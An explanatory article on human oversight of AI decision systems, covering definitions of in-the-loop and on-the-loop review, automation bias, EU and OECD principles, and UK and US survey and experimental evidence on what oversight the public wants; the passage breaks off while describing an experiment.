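# Human oversight of AI systems: what the public wants, what the rules require and how to make it work

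## What human oversight of AI means

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, overrule or stop it. It includes a clerk checking one output and a government withdrawing a whole system from use. It matters most where organisations let software recommend or make decisions about people, as in welfare, medicine and hiring.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies for housing benefit. A model reads her file, estimates that her income is over the limit and recommends refusal. A caseworker signs the refusal, and the benefits agency sends it to her. The model was wrong because it counted a one-off payment of back wages as regular income. In the field's terms, the woman is the affected person, and the caseworker, who checks individual outputs, is the reviewer. The agency, which uses the model in its own work, is the deployer. The company that developed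 the model and sells it under its own name is the provider.

Someone could have stepped in at several points. Before the model processed any files, the agency's managers could have allowed it to recommend approvals but not refusals. Once the model had produced its result, the caseworker could have opened the payslips and departed from the recommendation, which is called an override. After the letter arrived, the woman could have complained, and another official could have read the file afresh. An analyst reviewing the month's figures at head office might also have noticed a jump in refusals among people with irregular pay and had the model switched off. The caseworker, who sees one file, could not have noticed that jump, and the analyst would have noticed it only after this applicant had received her letter.

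### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person has taken or approved it. For example, a caseworker is in the loop if no refusal can leave the agency without the caseworker's signature. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A supervisor is on the loop if refusals go out automatically at midnight but the supervisor can hold any of them back during the day.

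In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that computer scientists use "human in the loop" loosely, both for an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking whether there would be a decision at all without the person. If not, the person's role is "constitutive", meaning it is a necessary part of the decision. If the system produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent or change them, the role is "corrective".

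This test separates arrangements that look almost the same. At one level of a well-known scale of automation from 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At the next level, it gives the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux treat this single step on the scale as a change of kind. If the caseworker is off sick, no refusals go out under the first arrangement and all of them go out under the second. A compulsory signature is still a gate, even if people sign mechanically.

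Baum and Laux use "oversight" only where the organisation has prepared and placed someone to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that being in the loop is not enough. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every file without judging any of them is in the loop, because each decision needs her click, but she is not overseeing the system. One person can be both in the loop and an overseer, but Baum and Laux treat this as a problem for the designer to mitigate, because that person is part of the process she is supposed to watch. Ordinary usage is broader and counts the caseworker as oversight as long as she can refuse to approve a file. This broader usage does no harm if nobody takes her approval as proof that she checked the file.

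Oversight also varies in timing. A supervisor on the loop may watch operations live, or review the logs every week and change how the system behaves in future. A person may also set limits beforehand and revise them with experience, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. Their example is a car's emergency brake. It acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but someone can adjust its sensitivity in advance.

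A check can still change an individual decision's outcome if it comes before the decision takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass. Complaints are hard to place in this scheme because an official who hears one corrects a single decision, but usually after it has taken effect. An applicant who is refused payment may lose her flat before anyone reads her complaint. The complaint becomes a real check on the refusal if the agency pays her provisionally until it has heard her case.

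### Three layers of oversight

The roles described so far belong to individuals, and an organisation has to fit them together. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The paper came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, and its twenty authors (Baum and Laux among them) include computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation has to assign to particular people and train them to do. They judge its effectiveness by how much rarer and less severe it makes harm. They divide oversight into at least three layers, which they illustrate with examples from hospitals.

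Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases. For example, a system designer may find that the model's performance is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining because of patients' reports. In the benefits agency, the caseworker would do the first kind, the analyst at head office the second, and an auditor the third, by comparing the refusals with benefits law.

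Having all the layers of oversight helps because each can miss errors that another would catch. If a model rejects people from one ethnic group more often than people from another in the same circumstances, each rejection may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern shows only in the totals. The layers also depend on each other for information. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same AI mistake helps only her own patients unless someone tells the people who can retrain the model.

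Adding overseers does not automatically improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of its two official overseers would take full responsibility. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Their framework is still a proposal. They have filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which shows that the categories are usable but not yet that adopting them helps an organisation catch more errors.

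### Automation bias, and trust as against trustworthiness

A well-placed reviewer may still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The caseworker commits an error of commission if she signs the refusal although the payslips in front of her contradict it. She commits an error of omission if the woman was also entitled to a supplement for her child but the caseworker didn't check because the model didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in aviation and in monitoring tasks has found both, and the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. People may miss signs that something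 is wrong, or they may trust the machine's output over their own judgement.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a person can remain responsible for the final decision while an AI system shifts her attention and confidence before she makes it. Baum and Laux add the case of a clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that her assessments of danger have come to match the system's. She may still overrule it, but her judgment is no longer an independent check on it.

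People can also rely too little on a system. After enough false alarms, they stop using an aid that is mostly right. Measuring a reviewer's work therefore takes at least two numbers: the detection rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers override, and the false override rate, which is the share of its right outputs that they override.

Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who approves every recommendation has a detection rate of zero, yet 95% of her decisions are correct. A colleague who overrides 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of the 950 right ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2%. She leaves 29 wrong decisions instead of 50: the 10 she missed and the 19 she introduced. If her false override rate rose above roughly 4%, she would introduce more mistakes than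 she corrected. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, so an agency that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment would weight them differently.

People often confuse trust, which is their willingness to rely on a system, with trustworthiness, which is whether the system and its operators deserve that reliance. In the same example, the reviewer who signs everything trusts the model too much, and one who overrides at random trusts it too little. *Trusting the Tool* summarises the research as recommending trust that matches how reliable the aid is.

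The public has a similar problem, because it has to decide how far to trust the oversight. An applicant who reads that a caseworker has reviewed her file cannot tell whether the review took ten minutes or ten seconds, so any reassurance she gets is the same in both cases.

### Where the principle comes from

Doubts about human supervisors are much older than the present rules. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants but also about flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are typically watching the system and taking over when it fails.

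Automation makes both jobs harder. Skills fade when people do not use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced at controlling the process when he has to take over, and by then something unusual has probably gone wrong. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. She also cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators write a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

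Bainbridge's most serious point is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to check them. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task."

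Not all of this applies to a benefits office. *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, and the half-hour limit is a poor guide to a caseworker's day because she is reading files, not watching a dial that never moves. The loss of skill applies rather well, since a caseworker who has only ever confirmed a model's assessments has had little practice making her own. The point about comparison applies only in part, because she may have information the model lacked, such as what an applicant told her by phone.

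The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the Commission set up, list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, with human agency and oversight first. The other six are safety and technical soundness, proper handling of personal data, openness about how systems work, fair treatment of people, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for results. The guidelines name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command" approaches as ways to achieve oversight. The last of these refers to authority over the system as a whole.

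The group's definitions differed from those Baum and Laux later proposed. In the wording reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Being able to intervene is a weaker condition than being necessary, so a supervisor with a veto over every decision could count as in the loop under the 2019 definition and as on the loop under the 2026 one. Anyone who reads a contract or policy that promises "a human in the loop" should find out which definition it uses.

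The guidelines were not binding. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, endorsed their seven requirements and added that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. On that view, oversight is one safeguard among several, and where it is weak, the others should be stronger. The EU has since made oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, in Article 14 of its AI Act.

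The other founding text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is a political commitment without legal force. The 2019 version spoke of "human determination", and governments replaced this with "human agency and oversight" only in May 2024 (Giardini and Fritz, 2024, *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*). The same revision called for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The preamble distinguishes between trust, as something digital change depends on, and the trustworthiness of AI systems, as a key factor in whether people adopt them.

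Neither the Commission nor the OECD specifies how well the overseer must perform, so an agency could arguably satisfy the wording with a caseworker who catches hardly any of the model's errors. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) discusses Bainbridge's argument alongside automation bias and Ben Green's 2022 argument that human-oversight policies for government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps.

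Bainbridge mentioned briefly that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. She offered this as a reason why people would stay in automated plants, but it doesn't show that they would be good at the job. An operator may therefore sit in the control room because the public wants him there, and still be unable to do what the public wants him to do. The woman whose refusal carries a caseworker's signature also has reason to ask whether a requirement that people support gives them the protection they expect from it.

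## What people ask for when they ask for human oversight

In recent British and American surveys, most people want a person involved when organisations use AI to make decisions about someone's health, job or liberty. They want several different things from that person, though, and it is easy to file all of them under "human oversight". At least five demands are worth keeping apart:

- Someone checks each output before it takes effect.
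- A person has the final say, above all when the person and the system disagree.
- Affected people can reach a human being and talk to them.
- Someone monitors the system after launch and can stop it.
- Somebody answers for the harm when the system gets things wrong.

The agency that refused the woman's housing benefit could meet any one of these five demands without meeting the others. A caseworker could check her refusal carefully and never speak to her. The agency could give her a phone number answered by friendly people who have no power to reopen her case. An analyst could check the refusal rate every week while nobody opens her file. An agency that responds to strong public support for oversight by adding an "approve" button has met at most one of the five demands.

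Some people want none of these things because they don't want AI involved in the decision at all. They tend to be easy to miss in headline figures, but they make up about half of the respondents in the American survey described below.

### A check on each output

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) is the most useful recent source on human checking because it asked about the same uses of AI with and without a check. The Foundation, a British charity, surveyed 8,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK between 30 July and 1 October 2025. It asked whether they would be happy for the National Health Service (NHS) to use AI in six situations, some clinical and some not. Half the respondents read that health care staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half read that the NHS did not intend anyone to check them.

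Net support, the share who were happy minus the share who were not, was much higher with the check. The gap was widest for decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Overall, it was slightly narrower than in 2024. But even when staff would check the AI's choice of medicine or course of treatment, 35% were not happy and 50% were, a net support of 15 percentage points. A hospital that adds a reviewer to such a system can expect fewer objections, but still many.

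It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from reassurance. Reading that staff will check may calm people, while reading that nobody will check may alarm people who had never thought about it. The survey had only these two groups, and a third group that read nothing about checks would have helped to separate the two effects.

The Health Foundation also made people choose which of two things mattered more when health services use AI:

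| Option A | Chose A | Option B | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools become available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules for AI | 71% | Encouragement for companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human check on the tool's outputs | 70% | Test results as fast as possible | 30% |
| Health advice that always comes from a person | 55% | Health advice as fast as possible | 45% |
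| The greatest possible accuracy | 50% | An explanation of the tool's results | 50% |

Much of the 70% support for a human check may reflect general caution rather than a strong attachment to human reviewers. Almost exactly as many people preferred evidence to quick access, and strict rules to help for industry, so people may have picked whichever option sounded like a safeguard. The question also didn't say how much longer the results would take, and someone willing to wait an extra day for a doctor to look at a scan might be unwilling to wait an extra month.

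A smaller survey with a better sample had similar results. In December 2025 the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,214 UK adults from a panel it recruits using randomly drawn addresses. According to a June 2026 UK government report, every use of AI in the NHS became less acceptable without human oversight, and acceptance fell most for the riskier clinical uses. People were least willing to accept AI that decides how urgently patients need care and who goes first.

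Support looks weaker for requiring a check every time. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,093 UK adults, conducted by Focaldata from 24 to 30 March 2026. Asked when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review, 36% said a professional would always have to review them. Respondents could instead choose one or more exceptions. The most common was for minor or non-urgent conditions (27%), followed by cases where AI had proved as accurate as professionals (23%) or more accurate (23%), and 16% would accept no review if that cut waiting times significantly.

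Insisting on a human reviewer is also different from disliking AI. Among people aged 65 and over, 47% said a professional must always review the decision, compared with 21% of those aged 18 to 24. Yet the youngest group was the most opposed to AI in clinical decisions, with 49% against it.

### The final say

Checking every output doesn't settle what should happen when the checker and the system disagree. King's College London asked people what they would want if an AI system approved by the NHS disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis. Most (55%) wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis before any decision. Another 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor, and 9% wanted to be told about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Only 7% chose to follow the AI if evidence showed it was more accurate than doctors in such cases.

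So 81% wanted a doctor to decide, but most of them wanted a second doctor to look again rather than their own doctor to overrule the machine. In the benefits agency, this would mean passing the file to another caseworker whenever the first caseworker and the model disagreed. Letting the first caseworker always overrule the model would satisfy far fewer people. The question doesn't specify whether the second doctor would see the AI's answer beforehand, which might keep them from giving an independent opinion. It also leaves out the time a second doctor would have to spend on every disagreement.

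How much people trust a human depends on the condition they imagine that person to be in. King's asked half its sample whether they would trust an AI system or a doctor more to get the right outcome in four tasks. It asked the other half to compare the AI with a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift. For predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke, 58% of the first group trusted the doctor more, compared with 45% of the second. For detecting skin cancer from photographs, the shares were about 51% and about 40%, and even for psychological therapy they were 78% and about 55%.

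In every task, more people still trusted the tired doctor than trusted the AI. But the size of the drop in trust suggests that people who ask for a doctor's judgement imagine a reasonably well-rested one. Hospitals and agencies can't always supply that, and someone who reviews AI outputs all day may be more like the tired doctor.

Outside medicine, more people want a human to have the final say than want AI with a human in charge of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. In an earlier Rutgers round in New Jersey, between 7% and 9% thought AI should make the final decision on those five matters.

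Between 45% and 54% of Americans said that AI should have no part in these decisions, so it would be wrong to conclude that nine in ten want AI used with human oversight. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call, and 26% said the same of parole. If a parole board introduces a risk score but leaves every decision to its members, it gives that 26% what they asked for. At least 45% would still object to the score, however carefully the board read it.

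### A person to talk to

More than 73% of 2,122 US adults told Johns Hopkins University researchers that they want a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). The demand held across party lines and even among the people who view AI most positively.

Explaining your case to a person is different from having a person check the decision. The woman in the benefits case may want to explain that the large payment on her record was back wages. A caseworker can review her file conscientiously without ever hearing that. But talking to someone won't get her the benefit she is owed unless that person can act on what she tells them.

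British respondents seem to care more about having a person check their test results than about getting advice from a person. When the Health Foundation asked them to choose, 70% put a human check above quick test results, but only 55% put advice from a person above quick advice. The comparison is rough because waiting for a test result differs from waiting for advice. Still, 45% would give up always hearing from a person to get advice sooner, and a service that had staff answer every enquiry would serve those people worse if it made them wait.

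Averages can hide the views of people who depend most on conversation. National Voices, an English coalition of health charities, held online workshops in March 2026 with 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability. The UK government report records that all three groups wanted plain information, the ability to speak to a person and the chance to opt out where needed. The carers doubted that AI could pick up emotional context and nuance. People with a learning disability worried about digital-first services and drew red lines around high-stakes decisions. A group of 26 is too small to show how common these views are, but their concerns show why an agency that offers human contact only through its app may fail the people who need it most.

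People can ask to speak to a person about an AI decision only if they know AI was involved. In the American survey by Rutgers University, 76% thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and 77% thought schools should disclose when they use it to evaluate students. King's asked about four uses of AI in the NHS, and for each, between 58% and 63% wanted patients to be told in advance and given the option to refuse. Majorities wanted this even for the two uses whose descriptions included a professional who would consider or assess what the AI produced. The NHS currently has no duty to offer patients an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians deliver their care.

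### Monitoring after launch, and someone to answer for harm

Few of these survey questions offer monitoring as an answer. People ask for it when they talk at length about how a system might go wrong over time. In workshops that Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in spring 2026, participants wanted continuous monitoring after deployment, clear accountability, and regulators who could step in when problems emerged. The unpaid carers in the National Voices workshops asked for clear benchmarks and a way to stop a system. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't provide it.

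Accountability is more awkward, because people are more likely to hold the person doing the checking responsible than anyone else. King's asked whom people would hold most responsible if a health professional used AI to examine a scan or an X-ray and a problem was missed. The most common answer, at 34%, was the doctor or other professional using the AI. Another 24% named the hospital or NHS trust that had introduced it, and 20% thought the responsibility would be shared. A further 10% named regulators, and only 6% named the company that developed the system.

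When a hospital puts a radiologist in charge of checking an AI system's readings, it also gives people someone to blame for errors. Blaming her is fair if she had the time and information to find the error. If she didn't, her review gives the patient someone to hold responsible but little protection, and blaming her may draw attention away from the people who chose the system or set her workload.

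Medical Protection, which helps doctors with legal claims, argues that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. Its deputy medical director warns of clinicians becoming a "liability sink", according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in making this argument, but participants in a February 2026 industry discussion, most of them from health care AI companies, raised the same worry, even though shifting liability away from clinicians might leave such companies with more of it.

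### What people put first when they have time to discuss it

Survey respondents give quick answers to questions that someone else has framed, whereas deliberative research gives a small group information, experts to question and time to argue. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the Health Foundation's polling with deliberative research. Members of the public from York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff took part in three workshops in March and April 2026, where they looked at real uses of AI and ways of regulating them, and considered how to weigh accuracy, speed and fairness against one another. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) gives the number of participants as 78, while the government's report from June, three months earlier, gives it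 as 75.

Participants put accuracy first, and generally wanted an AI tool to perform no worse than a clinician in the same field, with enough time and under real working conditions. They considered human oversight an important safeguard, particularly for riskier uses such as diagnosis, and saw AI as a tool to support clinicians. They welcomed speed as a way to cut waiting lists, but only once accuracy and oversight were secure. They would accept lighter requirements for administrative tasks, as long as robust oversight remained for every use.

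The survey could not have produced this ranking, because respondents never had to choose between accuracy and a human check. They chose between accuracy and explanation, where they split evenly, and between a human check and speed. The workshops suggest that people want the system to be right and want a person there in case it isn't, and a reviewer who approves everything would satisfy neither wish.

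The workshops have their own weaknesses. A group of 78 can show how people reason but not what share of the country agrees. The participants' conclusions also depend partly on which experts and examples the organisers chose. Representatives of the body that would use the findings helped design the research and could observe the workshops.

That body was the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, set it up in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, the same day as the Health Foundation's report. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the recommendations "respond directly" to what the public said.

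This description is fair for monitoring and disclosure. The Commission wants regulators to monitor AI-enabled devices for as long as they are in use, and patients to know when AI is used in their care. It also proposes staged authorisation, in which a new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller permission once it is shown to be safe and effective in practice. This suits people who want proof of accuracy. The MHRA's announcement says less about checks on individual outputs. It names meaningful human oversight as a condition of public support, but none of its measures would require a clinician to review each result.

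None of this is policy yet. According to the publication page for the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a separate response will come from across government.

### How far to rely on these numbers

Most of the figures come from online panels whose members chose to join. Rutgers describes its sample as nonprobability, meaning that researchers did not draw it at random from the whole population. Weighting can correct for having too few older people or too many city dwellers, but it can't fully correct for a sample whose members may be more at ease with technology than people of the same age who don't answer online surveys. The Health Foundation tried to reduce this problem by telephoning 240 people at risk of digital exclusion. Ipsos's panel, recruited from random addresses, offers the best reassurance available because its members showed the same preference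 for oversight, strongest in the same kinds of decision.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. A right to talk to a human sounds good, and respondents give up nothing by supporting it. Fewer than 6% of Americans in the Rutgers survey disagreed with any of its disclosure requirements, which makes it impossible to distinguish strong support from polite agreement. Experiments that make people give something up for oversight are a more demanding test.

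The King's survey shows how much answers can vary with the options offered, even among the same people in the same week. When the options included a second doctor, 7% would follow an AI that was more accurate than doctors. When people could select as many circumstances as they liked, 23% were comfortable with AI deciding without any review once it had proved more accurate than professionals. The survey could therefore be cited to argue either that the public rejects AI decisions or that it is becoming more willing to accept them.

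Results differ between surveys in a similar way. The Health Foundation found 54% in favour of AI for patient care and 33% against, while King's found 37% in favour of AI that helps professionals with clinical decisions and 38% against. King's mentioned the professionals in its question, which should have raised support if anything. But it also let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 23% did. The samples and dates differ too, so the middle option is probably only part of the explanation.

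Forced choices hide undecided people. When the Health Foundation asked whether AI is safe to use for patient care, 32% agreed and 23% disagreed. The other 45% took neither side or didn't know, yet the answers to the forced choices added up to 100%.

Most people are also judging uses of AI that they have only imagined. The government's report includes a review of 32 studies of British attitudes to AI in health care. Human oversight was the most consistent condition for accepting AI, but most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, and many of the samples were small and unrepresentative. In the King's survey, 171 people said a health professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them, and 54% of them were comfortable with it. Among everyone else, 24% thought they would be. Experience may have made people more relaxed, or clinicians may have been more open about using chatbots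 with patients who already seemed relaxed.

The check is hypothetical as well. People in the Health Foundation's survey read that staff would check the AI's decisions, but not how long staff would spend or how many errors they would catch. Respondents probably pictured a check that works. Their answers are good evidence that they want such a check, but don't show that they would be satisfied with the reviews that busy organisations carry out.

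Finally, the detailed British figures are all about health care, and a national average may not reflect the views of the people a particular system affects. In the Health Foundation's survey, more people expected AI to make care worse (28%) than better (22%) in only one group, which includes casual workers and people who depend on the state for their income. Many applicants for housing benefit would fall into that group. A benefits agency that wants to know what its applicants expect from a caseworker's review would do better to ask them than to rely on the 70%.

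## Why people want it, and how far that should guide designers

People ask for different kinds of human oversight, for different reasons. Some want a caseworker to catch mistakes, so a caseworker who misses them is of no use to them. Others want a chance to explain themselves, which they may value even if the decision doesn't change.

### The reasons

Many people expect humans to get more decisions right. Bansak and Paulson (2024) tested this in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* with a conjoint experiment, in which about 9,000 US respondents chose between descriptions of decision-makers whose features varied at random. The decision-makers would decide whether to release defendants before trial or grant bank loans. Each description stated whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, the rate of crimes or loan defaults, and how often the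 decision-maker wrongly treated white and minority people as risks.

Because the features varied at random, Bansak and Paulson could compare how people judged humans and algorithms with the same record. On average, people preferred the humans. This preference came from a sizeable group who believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of about the same size believed the opposite and favoured algorithms, though slightly less strongly. Both groups' preferences seem to largely reflect predictions about performance, which evidence could prove wrong. The experiment included no algorithm with a human reviewer, so it doesn't show how many mistakes people expect a reviewer to catch.

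People also want someone to consider their particular circumstances. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters with official decisions about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was entirely automated. People rated the human decisions as fairer, by about half a point or more on a seven-point scale when the letter gave no reasons specific to the case. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the letter explained why the applicant was unsuccessful or what would have changed the outcome.

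So a good explanation can give people part of what they hope to get from a human. If the letter about the woman's housing benefit had named the payment that took her over the limit, she would have seen that the agency had looked at her own income, and she would have spotted the mistake.

An explanation alone doesn't give the applicant a chance to respond. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 US adults to judge five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme. Nine features of the proposals varied at random. People found a proposal more acceptable if it included notice to those affected, an explanation of the decision, the option of a hearing and a human in the decision process. In Haim and Yogev's view, these features all give the affected person more agency.

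Responsibility is another reason researchers give. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, describe accountability as the state's obligation to justify its conduct to citizens, who must be able to demand reasons and impose sanctions. They argue that algorithms make this harder because discretion moves to the people who develop and install them, while citizens often can't opt out of the decision. A named caseworker gives the applicant someone to question, but the caseworker may have no good answer if the refusal results from a choice the provider's engineers made years earlier.

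Finally, people want to be able to get a decision reversed. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) found that UK residents were 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to choose a system for issuing permits if applicants could not appeal. The descriptions did not specify who would hear the appeal, so people were responding to the possibility of reversal and may have assumed that a human would decide.

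### How much people will give up for it

The same experiment is the best evidence on how human involvement compares with other things people want from a public service. Horvath and colleagues questioned 2,143 UK residents in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Each person chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas, then between pairs for parking permits. Half read that parking permits depended on location and that officials had little discretion. The other half read that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which gave officials a lot of discretion. Every system used AI, but the algorithm's share of the decision ranged from a quarter to all of it.

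The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people would choose a system:

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
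| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, human involvement raised acceptance, but accuracy and cost mattered much more. The effect of human involvement is statistically firm only for visas. The +3 for parking is significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the +1 is indistinguishable from zero. Where officials had wide discretion, people liked a human share of 25% (+4) but not a larger one. They may have doubted that officials would judge need fairly, but the experiment did not test this.

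In the visa study, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 points, so having an official make most of the decision had about the same effect as raising accuracy by five percentage points. That effect is small next to the survey majorities, but for an agency that decides 10,000 applications, five percentage points of accuracy is 500 wrong decisions.

Horvath and colleagues also expected people to be more forgiving of an inaccurate or secretive system if humans did more of the work, but they found little evidence of this. The clearest exception was that people minded expensive parking systems less when officials had little discretion but made most of the decision. An agency that buys a poor model shouldn't count on its caseworkers to make the public tolerate it.

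These figures are a limited guide. It is hard to picture an official making 75% of a decision, and that isn't the same as a reviewer checking every output. Even the systems with no human share had an administrator who "processes the application", so the experiment may understate how strongly people would react to a system with no human involved. The weight people gave to accuracy also depends on the range they saw. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts wrong decisions from one in five to one in a hundred, which few real upgrades achieve.

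In Germany, König and colleagues found that people would give up other safeguards for fairly small gains in effectiveness. In two studies, more than 3,000 participants each made ten choices, picking one of two algorithms or none. The algorithms predicted either burglaries or skin cancer. They differed in running costs, in how far outsiders could scrutinise them, in whether the people concerned had a say in the design, and in their true positive rate (the share of actual burglaries or cancers they predicted).

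On average, participants would give up testing by independent experts if the algorithm predicted about four to six more of every 100 cases. They gave even less weight to stakeholder involvement. They preferred an algorithm to none even when it predicted 10 of every 100 burglaries, cost each household 6 euros a year, and came with no transparency or stakeholder involvement. They valued independent testing no more than the police department's own understanding of how its system worked, although an outside test is the more demanding check.

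These studies did not test the effect of having a human in the loop because König and colleagues considered complete automation unrealistic in both uses. To keep the task simple, they also described performance only by the true positive rate. But an algorithm can predict more burglaries by flagging more streets, which sends police to places where nothing was going to happen. If participants had known how many false alarms came with each extra burglary predicted, they might have been less willing to give up transparency for better performance.

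### Why majorities and trade-offs can both be right

In the surveys, large majorities favoured human checks, while in the permit experiment, more human involvement moved choices by about four points. These findings are compatible because the surveys and the experiment measured different things. If everyone mildly preferred more human involvement but cared a good deal more about accuracy, a survey that asked only about human involvement would find 100% in favour. In a conjoint experiment, accuracy would decide most choices between two systems, and human involvement would matter only when the systems were otherwise close, so its effect could easily be a few points.

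People are also poor at reporting how much things matter to them. According to König and colleagues, this is why market researchers developed conjoint experiments. Someone can sincerely call both transparency and effectiveness very important and still choose effectiveness nearly every time. Similarly, the researcher G. Schaap says in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) that the public debate suggests people find algorithms scary, but that when people make choices in concrete situations, "the objections suddenly fall away" and they focus mainly on what they stand to gain.

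However, the choices are not clearly a better guide to people's real preferences than the survey answers are. Choosing between two columns of a table is no more natural than answering a survey, and few citizens will ever see a public service described so completely. Haim and Yogev also found that the policy area affected judgements of acceptability and fairness more than any other feature did, while accuracy mattered most for judgements of efficiency. Designers can therefore learn little about parole decisions from a study of parking permits.

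The findings from the two kinds of research are fairly consistent where they overlap. Participants in both the British health care workshops and the permit experiment put accuracy first but still wanted a human involved. The surveys show that most people would rather have a human involved, and the experiments show that many would accept less human involvement if a system made clearly fewer mistakes.

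### An experiment on adjusting the algorithm

Unlike these experiments, *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) let participants oversee the algorithm themselves, so it could measure whether oversight made people more willing to use an algorithm and whether it improved the results.

The participants were 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. They had to predict the percentile rank of 20 American high school students in a national maths test. For each student they saw nine facts, such as family background, favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. More accurate predictions could earn them more money.

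Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked estimates that differed by no more than two percentiles for any student, so people who chose the model weren't choosing better advice. A random group of 108 had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other 184 could change them as much as they liked. Nobody learned during the experiment how accurate their predictions were.

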